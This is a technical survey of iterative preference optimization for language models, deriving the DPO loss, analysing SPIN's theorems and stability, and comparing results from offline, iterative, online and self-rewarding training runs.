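# Iterative preference optimization against a model's own earlier checkpoints

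## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and what one round does

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model in rounds. In each round, a saved copy of the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a person or a program marks some answers as better than others, and training makes the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Many of the worse answers, and in some methods all of them, come from earlier copies of the same model. Developers use this method after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, mainly to make the model follow instructions better or solve mathematics problems more reliably.

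A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The products are tiny, so the formulas use logarithms. If a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −50, its tokens average −0.5 each, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 per token. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy's weights at one point in training.

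Most runs start from a checkpoint that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. The SFT loss is the average of $-\log \pi(y|x)$ over a dataset of prompts $x$ and answers $y$. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches the distribution of the answers in the data. SFT uses only good examples, while a preference pair also includes a bad one. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser), also called a negative. The judge that picks the winner may be a person, a reward model, another language model or an automatic checker that compares a final result with the known solution.

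### From a reward to a loss on pairs

A reward model is a judge that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer. It usually learns from human comparisons, and the usual link between its numbers and those comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference in reward matters:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

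Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such a model first and then trains the policy to earn high reward. A reward model is only an approximation, though, and a policy free to move anywhere would tend toward answers that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in most cases the SFT model:

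$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the policy puts much weight on answers that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. (Chen and colleagues write λ for it.)

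This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one expectation, and the objective becomes −β times the average of $\log\big[\pi(y|x) / (\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta})\big]$. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, makes it one. The average is then a KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

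$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula shifts the reference model's probabilities toward high-reward answers. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 0.1 and by about 1.1 when β = 1.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to RLHF, gets round this by solving for the reward instead:

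$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now insert this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer wins. The result is the DPO loss:

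$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

Training on this loss needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning step. Call the quantity inside σ the margin, $m$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient is

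$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, raising the chosen answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred to the chosen one. Pairs whose rejected answer has the higher implied reward therefore get the most weight, and pairs where the chosen answer already leads by a wide margin get little.

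Suppose β = 0.1, a common default, and the policy starts identical to the reference model. Both give the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. The margin is 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −48 and −57. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 5, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7. The loss has fallen to about 0.403 and the weight to about 0.33.

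Most of that progress came from the rejected answer, which is now about 150 times less probable than before, while the chosen answer is only about seven times more probable. This split doesn't affect the loss, and the margin would still be 0.7 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected answer's by 10. A smaller β also makes the weight fall more slowly. At β = 0.01, the same changes give a margin of 0.07, and the weight is still 0.48.

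### One round as a procedure

DPO as first published is a loss for a fixed set of pairs. A round puts that loss inside a loop:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from a checkpoint. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, drew four.
2. Label them. With a reward model, the usual practice is to take the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and to discard the rest. For mathematics, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and skip the prompt if the samples are all right or all wrong.
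3. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, keeping the reference model frozen.
4. Save the new checkpoint and go back to the first step, often with new prompts.

Some methods change the labelling step. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), by Chen and colleagues, always labels a human-written answer as chosen and the checkpoint's answer as rejected. In self-rewarding training, the model itself acts as the judge. The SPIN paper counts iterations from 0, so its iteration 0 is round 1 here.

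Training a program against copies of itself is a much older idea than language models. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, TD-Gammon in the 1990s and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 all learned through self-play, and Chen and colleagues place SPIN in that tradition. Meanwhile, RLHF teams had begun to collect comparisons repeatedly. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic researchers updated their reward model and policy roughly every week with new human feedback.

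Xu and colleagues applied the loop to DPO in December 2023, though their main proposal was a different loss, Pairwise Cringe. It contrasts each token of a rejected answer with a likely alternative token, and a gate reduces the loss once the chosen answer is far enough ahead. They ran both losses through two rounds and named the DPO version Iterative DPO. Round 1 used 10,000 prompts with human-labelled pairs. For round 2, the round-1 model answered 20,000 more prompts, a reward model labelled the answers, and training used the old and new pairs together. On the 805 test prompts of AlpacaFarm, a framework for comparing such methods, the win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003 rose from 50.2% to 53.6% with DPO and from 52.0% to 54.7% with Pairwise Cringe. These gains are modest, and fresh answers may not be the only cause, since round 2 also added new prompts and a reward model. Experiments in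 2025 that refreshed the answers much more often found far larger gains.

### Three jobs for an earlier checkpoint

An earlier checkpoint can generate the answers, serve as the reference model in the loss, or supply the starting weights for training. These roles are easy to confuse because SPIN, as published, uses the most recent checkpoint for all three. Other methods split the roles among different checkpoints.

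| Method | Writes the new answers | Reference model | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, as published | Last checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
| Pairwise Cringe, round 2 | Round-1 checkpoint | None (the loss has no KL term) | SFT model |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Most recent copy | Same copy, refreshed with it | Training continues without a restart |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, open-ended instructions | Most recent copy | Original model, frozen throughout | Training continues without a restart |

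The model that writes the answers determines which mistakes appear in the data, and the reference model determines where the margin is zero. If the new checkpoint in the example above became the reference model, that pair's margin would return to 0 and its weight to 0.5, and training would push the two answers apart again. If the old reference model were kept, the pair would start the next round with a margin of 0.7 and a weight of 0.33. The starting weights determine whether changes accumulate across rounds. Xu and colleagues began both rounds from the SFT model, so round 1's progress carried over to round 2 only through the answers the round-1 model wrote.

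Published descriptions can be misleading about which checkpoints supply the rejected answers and the reference model. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, report that SPIN's released code draws the rejected answers evenly from the last two checkpoints but uses only the last one as the reference model. They call this inconsistent, because in the original DPO setting both answers in a pair come from the reference model. The objection has theoretical merit, but in practice one can compute the DPO loss for any pair, whatever the source of its answers. Lanchantin and colleagues count this as an advantage of DPO, but they also note a related drawback, which is that no theorem establishes how much a fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward.

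### The tests behind the numbers

Four public benchmarks recur in this literature.

- AlpacaEval 2 sets a model's answers to 805 instructions against fixed reference answers, and a language model picks the winner. Most papers, among them *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), report the length-controlled win rate: the share of comparisons won, with a statistical adjustment for answer length.
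- Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts from users of the Chatbot Arena website.
- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, and a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, averaged scores in its first version over six datasets: ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common-sense reasoning, MMLU for knowledge across many subjects, TruthfulQA for resistance to common falsehoods, and GSM8K for school mathematics.

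AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the scores a lot. One model trained by Lanchantin and colleagues won 83.1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4-1106 as judge and 62.8% with GPT-4o. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the judge is the same.

### Offline, iterative and online training

The three regimes differ in how often developers refresh the model that writes the answers. In offline training they never do. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that the preference data are usually collected before training and left unchanged, and that the answers often come from a different model. In iterative training, developers refresh the answering model once per round, typically after a full pass through the data. In fully online training,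 they refresh it at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a loop in which the current policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair for the next DPO update. Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy, or stale, if they come from an older checkpoint. In an iterative run, the answers grow staler with every update until the round ends.

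Lanchantin and colleagues place offline and online training on one scale, *s*, the number of weight updates between refreshes. It is infinite for offline training and 1 for online training, and they call the values in between semi-online. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at several values of *s*. In the table, Math500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the other two columns use GPT-4-1106 as judge.

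| Updates between refreshes (*s*) | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate, % | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| 5 | – | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from refreshing at all, and the differences between *s* = 10 and *s* = 1 are close to the margin of error. This helps anyone paying for the computation, because a larger *s* allows the answers for a whole interval to be generated in parallel while training continues.

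These results, however, are not evidence about runs of two or three long rounds. In the open-ended task, 32 updates made up a full pass through the 1,000 prompts, so *s* = 100 meant about three passes over the same stale answers. In mathematics, a full pass takes roughly 4,000 updates (own calculation from the dataset and batch sizes), and even the semi-online run that least often refreshed the model that generated its answers did so about forty times in that span.

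Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested rounds in the ordinary sense in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a "golden" reward model, used it to label the original pairs, and kept it for the final evaluation. A trusted score like this, held apart from training, is called a gold score. A second reward model, fitted to those pairs, supplied the labels inside the loop, and its output is called the proxy score. With Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3%. Iterative DPO passed that only in the third round, reaching 41.2% after round 1, 61.8% after round 2 and 72.7% after round 3. The whole iterative run took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO. The slow start may be partly due to the common practice of giving each round only its own share of the prompts.

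Researchers still disagree about why refreshing helps. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that policies trained offline were better than online ones at telling good answers from bad but wrote worse answers. It attributed this to on-policy sampling, which keeps updating the training data as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. Their iterative run beat offline DPO without any outside information, since its separate reward model learned from the same pairs. They credit that reward model, which in their tests matched the true preference probabilities more closely than a DPO policy did and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers. To test the idea, they used its probabilities in offline training, with no fresh answers, and the win rate rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. That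 closes about half of the gap to the third round (own calculation). The older explanation, that a policy gains most from pairs that contain its current mistakes, could account for the rest.

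## Training on human answers against the last checkpoint's answers

SPIN needs no judge, because Chen and colleagues assume that the human-written answer to a prompt is better than whatever the current model writes. They proposed the method for developers who have run SFT on a dataset, gain little from repeating it and have no preference labels. Each round uses the last checkpoint to generate one answer to each prompt in that dataset, pairs it with the human answer, and trains on the pairs. The next round reuses the same prompts and human answers, so only the rejected answers change.

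One example prompt in the paper is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset answer includes a disclaimer about not having current data and gives buses as historically the most popular choice. The starting model gave exact percentages, probably made up, for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After training, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages.

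### From a two-player game to a loss

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from a game. One player is a scoring function $f(x,y)$, whose task is to give human answers higher scores than the last checkpoint's answers. The other is a policy, whose task is to write answers that score as highly as human ones. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of the human answers, $\pi_t$ the checkpoint after round $t$, $y$ a human answer and $y'$ an answer sampled from $\pi_t$. The scoring function should make the average of $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$ large. That average has no upper limit, because $f$ can always score the model's answers lower still, so the paper minimizes a logistic loss of the gap instead:

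$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z)$$

In this game, the policy maximizes the RLHF objective, with $f$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference model and $\lambda$ as the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_t(y|x)\exp(f(x,y)/\lambda)$.

Solving the two problems in turn would take two training runs per round. Restricting the scoring function to the form $f(x,y) = \lambda \log\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x)\big]$ merges them into one. When this form is substituted into the formula for the best policy, $\pi_t$ cancels and $\pi_\theta$ remains, so fitting the scoring function also produces the next policy. Putting the same $f$ into the logistic loss gives the loss for the whole round, which is the DPO loss with $y$ as the chosen answer, $y'$ as the rejected one and $\lambda$ in place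 of $\beta$.

DPO, however, is derived from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, while SPIN does not model preferences and would also work with other convex, decreasing losses. Chen and colleagues compare the game to generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce realistic data and a second to detect the fakes. In SPIN, both parts are versions of the same language model.

### What the two theorems prove

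Theorem 5.2 shows that if the last checkpoint's answers already have the same distribution as the human answers, $\pi_{\text{data}}$, then leaving the checkpoint unchanged minimizes the loss for any λ. The theorem assumes that ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's weights reproduces $\pi_{\text{data}}$ exactly. The proof uses the fact that when both answers come from the same distribution, each pair is equally likely to occur in either order, so margins of $m$ and $-m$ are equally likely. By convexity, the average of $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss of the unchanged checkpoint.

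If the last checkpoint does not match the human answers, the theorem guarantees that some value of λ gives the loss a lower minimum elsewhere. The proof evaluates the loss of a policy equal to $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and lets λ grow from zero. The loss starts at $\ell(0)$ with a slope of

$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{data}})\big]$$

The slope is negative whenever the two distributions differ, so for small enough λ the human distribution beats the checkpoint.

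Theorem 5.4 describes where a round ends. It assumes the logistic loss, training that reaches the global minimum, and a model flexible enough to represent the result. The new checkpoint is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Answers that the checkpoint writes less often than humans do become more likely, and answers that it writes more often become less likely. The two theorems show that the model stops changing once it matches the human distribution and that each round moves probabilities in the right direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the process converges to the human distribution, but the theorems don't prove this, because a round can move probabilities too far.

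### How far one exact round moves

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. People give A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the starting model gives each with probability 0.5. With λ = 2, the exponent in Theorem 5.4 is one half. The ratios of human to model probability are 1.6 and 0.4, and their square roots are 1.265 and 0.632. Multiplying these by the model's starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.632 and 0.316, which rescale to sum to 1, so A has a probability of 0.667 after the first round. The next two rounds raise it to 0.739 and then 0.771. These figures, like the rest of this stability analysis, are my own calculations.

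The pattern is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. Let $d_t$ be the model's log-odds minus the human log-odds. Taking logarithms in Theorem 5.4 gives

$$d_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) d_t$$

Every exact round multiplies the gap by the same factor, regardless of the probabilities. When λ is above 1, the gap shrinks smoothly, and at λ = 1 it closes in a single round. Between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots the human distribution but ends each round closer to it. At 0.5 the factor is −1, so the model alternates between the same two points indefinitely. Below 0.5, the model overshoots by more each round.

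| λ | Factor on the gap | A after round 1 | A after round 2 | A after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.864 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.970 | 0.150 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | about 10⁻⁴⁸ | almost exactly 1 |

The experiments used the value in the bottom row. In the paper's appendix, the coefficient is written β and is 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. If training had reached the exact optimum, the early rounds would have severely degraded the model.

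Training stopped far short of its exact optimum. Suppose a round moves the log-odds by $s$ times the gap, leaving a gap $1 - s$ times as large. The gap shrinks only if $s$ is between 0 and 2, while the exact optimum at λ = 0.1 has $s = 10$. Training is therefore stable only if it covers less than a fifth of the distance to its optimum. In the original run, round 1 consisted of roughly 1,560 weight updates at a very low peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each prompt also has only one human answer and one model answer, which is too little to estimate the probabilities that the theorem compares. The model can learn only patterns that recur across thousands of prompts, such as tone, length or a habit of quoting statistics. At λ = 0.1, the short training run probably limits movement more than the KL penalty does.

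A measurement in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that SPIN stays far from its theoretical end point. During the second round, human answers had higher implied rewards but lower log-probabilities than the model's answers. If the model had matched the human distribution, both kinds of answer would have had the same average log-probability.

### The original results

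Chen and colleagues started from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after Hugging Face had fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds of two epochs (full passes through the data) each. From round 2 on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, most of it for training and about six hours for writing answers (own calculation from the paper's estimates).

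| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| Gain over the round before | – | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
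| MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.46 | 6.65 | 6.78 | – |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the rise in the leaderboard average (own calculation), while MMLU fell by about a point. For comparison, one more epoch of SFT on the full dataset lowered the average to 57.23. DPO from the same starting model, on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, reached 61.31, a score SPIN passed in round 2. Running DPO on those pairs after round 4 of SPIN raised the average to 64.05.

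The paper interprets the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit, but the training settings may explain part of the pattern. The learning rate fell to a fifth of its earlier value in round 3, and λ rose fiftyfold in round 4. At λ = 5, a pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.007 once the log-odds of its two answers have moved by 1. At λ = 0.1, the same movement leaves the weight at 0.475 (own calculation). Round 4 therefore had little room to change the model. Raising λ near the end fits the stability analysis because it makes overshooting less likely, but it also makes a gain of 0.19 weak evidence that the model had reached its limit.

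To check whether new rounds are needed, Chen and colleagues trained on the round-1 pairs for additional epochs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs. Scores then levelled off without falling, and extra training on the round-1 pairs never matched round 2. This is good evidence for starting a new round, and it rules out the explanation that round 2 did better only because it added more weight updates. But a new round also brings in fresh rejected answers and resets the reference model, and the test cannot separate these two effects.

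### Four re-runs

Later researchers ran SPIN as a baseline for other methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Wang, Sun and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They used the same starting model and also drew 50,000 UltraChat prompts, but trained each of their five rounds only on new pairs. They tested on ten tasks, including GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify.

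Others used different models and data. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset and colleagues (2024) started from Orca-2.5, another fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and used GPT-4-Turbo's answer as the chosen answer in each pair. They ran three rounds, each with a different set of about 20,000 prompts and five sampled answers per prompt. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B themselves, then ran four rounds with a few thousand new prompts in each and chosen answers from public datasets. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in experiments from the second half of 2024. They call their version "SPIN-style" because its chosen answers came from GPT-4o rather than the model's SFT data.

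| Study | Measure | Start | SPIN, by round | An alternative in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Average of ten tasks | 38.56 | 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92, 40.62 | SFT on 200,000 answers: 42.01 |
| Rosset and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.76 | 16.18 (round 3) | Offline DPO: 19.49 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.73 | 5.63, 7.09, 4.97, 8.93 | Self-rewarding, round 4: 19.92 |
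| Tsai and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, against GPT-4o | 31.71 | 35.17 (round 3) | Offline DPO: 37.02 |

The win rates cannot be compared between rows because the judges and opponents differ. Within each row, SPIN improved on its starting point, though by only 0.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B, and at least one alternative did better. The DPO runs used preference labels from GPT-4 and SPIN did not, so it is unsurprising when DPO does better.

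The comparison with SFT weakens the case for SPIN more, since SFT uses the same kind of data. Wang, Sun and colleagues ran SFT for two epochs on 50,000 answers, as many as SPIN had. The model averaged 40.65, which matches SPIN's last round and is half a point below its best. The original paper found that more SFT made the model worse. On GSM8K, further SFT lowered the score from 26.76 to 25.85 in the original experiment but raised it from 25.85 to 42.25 in the repeat. The most likely cause is different SFT settings, which would mean that the original evidence for SPIN depended partly on a weak baseline.

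The repeat also peaked in round 3, and its gains were concentrated in two tasks. By round 5, GSM8K had risen by about 10 points and IFEval by about 20. The average of the other eight tasks rose from 44.6 at the start to 45.0 in round 3, then fell to 43.5 (own calculation). Most of the model's other abilities had slightly declined, so the higher overall average does not show a general improvement.

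On Llama 3.1 8B, SPIN's length-controlled win rate stayed below the SFT model's until round 4. Its Arena-Hard score ranged from 3.5 to 4.7 over the four rounds, below the SFT model's 6.3, but its MT-Bench score rose from 4.81 to 5.11. The average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 went from 1,324 characters to 1,712, 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404 in successive rounds, and the win rate fell whenever the length rose. Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that rejected the lowest-scoring of several model answers, and its results fluctuated in the same way.

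The stability analysis predicts alternation when a round overshoots. If the model's answers are longer than the human ones, nearly every pair rewards brevity. The next checkpoint may then write answers that are too short, and the next pairs will reward length. Overshooting is possible at β = 0.1, the value used in this run. However, this explanation is untested, and the swings did not grow. Both variants used the same prompts in the same order, so differences between batches could also have produced the pattern.

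In the run on Orca-2.5, results varied by benchmark. MT-Bench rose from 6.88 to 7.55, slightly above the 7.48 of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), in which GPT-4-Turbo rates all the answers and can prefer either the teacher's or the model's. TruthfulQA rose from 48.9% to 60.1%. GSM8K, the test on which the original SPIN run gained most, fell from 63.5% to 44.8%. DNO's score on GSM8K also fell, to 54.2%, so always preferring the teacher's answer is not the only cause of the drop. The starting points also differed, with Orca-2.5 already solving more than twice as many of these problems as the original SPIN model.

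Tsai and colleagues found a gain of 3.5 points when GPT-4o was the opponent. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 49.64% to 50.30% against an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4o both wrote the chosen answers and judged the comparisons, which may have inflated the gain. They trained each configuration only once.

### The ceiling set by the chosen answers

SPIN has the same target as SFT, the distribution of answers in the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how good the model can become. In their experiments, the target answers came from UltraChat dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models wrote, although the paper describes the dataset as human-annotated. Since a stronger model wrote every chosen answer, the experiment is better understood as a small model learning to imitate a larger one. The paper presents SPIN as a way for a model to improve without feedback from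 stronger models, which is true in the sense that no stronger model labelled any pairs.

How much SPIN can improve a model therefore depends on how far the model starts from its dataset. Where the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own, SPIN makes the model worse. Tsai and colleagues probably saw the same effect in their SFT baseline, which used highly rated answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After ten epochs, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had dropped from 31.71% to 24.01%. They suspect that many of those answers, which came from 2023 models, were worse than what the newer model could already write. Using GPT-4o's answers instead, as they did for the SPIN-style run, leaves more room for improvement, but the model is then no longer improving on its own.

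In practice, a model can score higher than the answers it is trained to prefer. Rosset and colleagues trained a variant called DNO-Restrictive only on pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo's answer had won. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo gave the model's answers an average of 5.21 out of 6 and its own answers 4.87. Preference training moves a model in the direction from rejected answers to chosen ones, and can move it past the chosen ones. The ratings cannot show whether the model's answers were really better or only had more of what GPT-4-Turbo rates highly.

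### Better answers labelled as worse

SPIN always treats the model's answer as worse than the dataset's, so it produces wrong labels once the model can match its dataset. In the DNO-Restrictive run, about 10% of the model's sampled answers beat GPT-4-Turbo's answer to the same prompt in round 1, 22% in round 2 and 26% in round 3 (own calculation from average wins per prompt). SPIN would label all of these answers as rejected. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4-Turbo was judging its own answers against the model's.

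Many other pairs are close to ties. In round 3, SPIN would have created about 100,000 pairs, but only 9,900 passed the study's filter, which required GPT-4-Turbo's answer to have a high rating and to score at least two points above the other answer. The weighting in the DPO loss increases the harm from wrong labels, because a wrongly labelled pair that the model is slow to fit continues to influence training for longer than a correct one.

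DNO-Restrictive also helps measure the harm from doubtful pairs, since it differs from SPIN mainly in leaving them out. Its length-controlled win rate was 21.61%, compared with 16.18% for SPIN and 22.59% for full DNO, so filtering alone closed about 85% of the gap between SPIN and DNO. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, DNO-Restrictive scored 37.98%, SPIN 35.17% and DNO 43.90%, and filtering closed only about a third of the gap (own calculations). Removing bad pairs helped in both studies, but the results differ on how much is left to gain from pairs that SPIN can never form, in which the model's own answer wins. Such pairs become common as the model improves. In DNO's third round, the model's answer beat GPT-4-Turbo's in 32,400 of about 50,400 new pairs.

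## Labelling pairs when the model writes both answers

SPIN always treats the model's own answer as the rejected one, because it has no judge to identify when that answer is better. With a judge, a checkpoint can write several answers to each prompt, and a better and a worse one become the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. The chosen answers then improve along with the model, so the judge limits further improvement instead of a fixed dataset, since training can only favour answers the judge can identify as better. Developers have used the model itself, a separate reward or preference model, and programs that check final answers as judges.

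### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write the answers and grade them. They first trained it on about 3,200 examples of following instructions and another 1,630 of grading. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of answers written and ranked by people. Each grading example ended in a score out of 5, and they kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

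A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts for each round. The current checkpoint wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Yuan and colleagues averaged the three grades because grades for the same answer varied. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, unless their scores were equal. The checkpoint therefore generated 16 texts per prompt: four answers and twelve assessments (own calculation). Round 1 yielded 3,964 pairs and round 2 yielded 6,942.

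Over the two rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.78 to 7.25. The win rate is not adjusted for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so part of the gain may come from longer answers. In a blind test on 50 instructions, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

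The model also became a slightly better judge over the two rounds, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human-ranked grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, about four fifths of the total improvement (own calculation). The team also used an outside judge, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training within a round.

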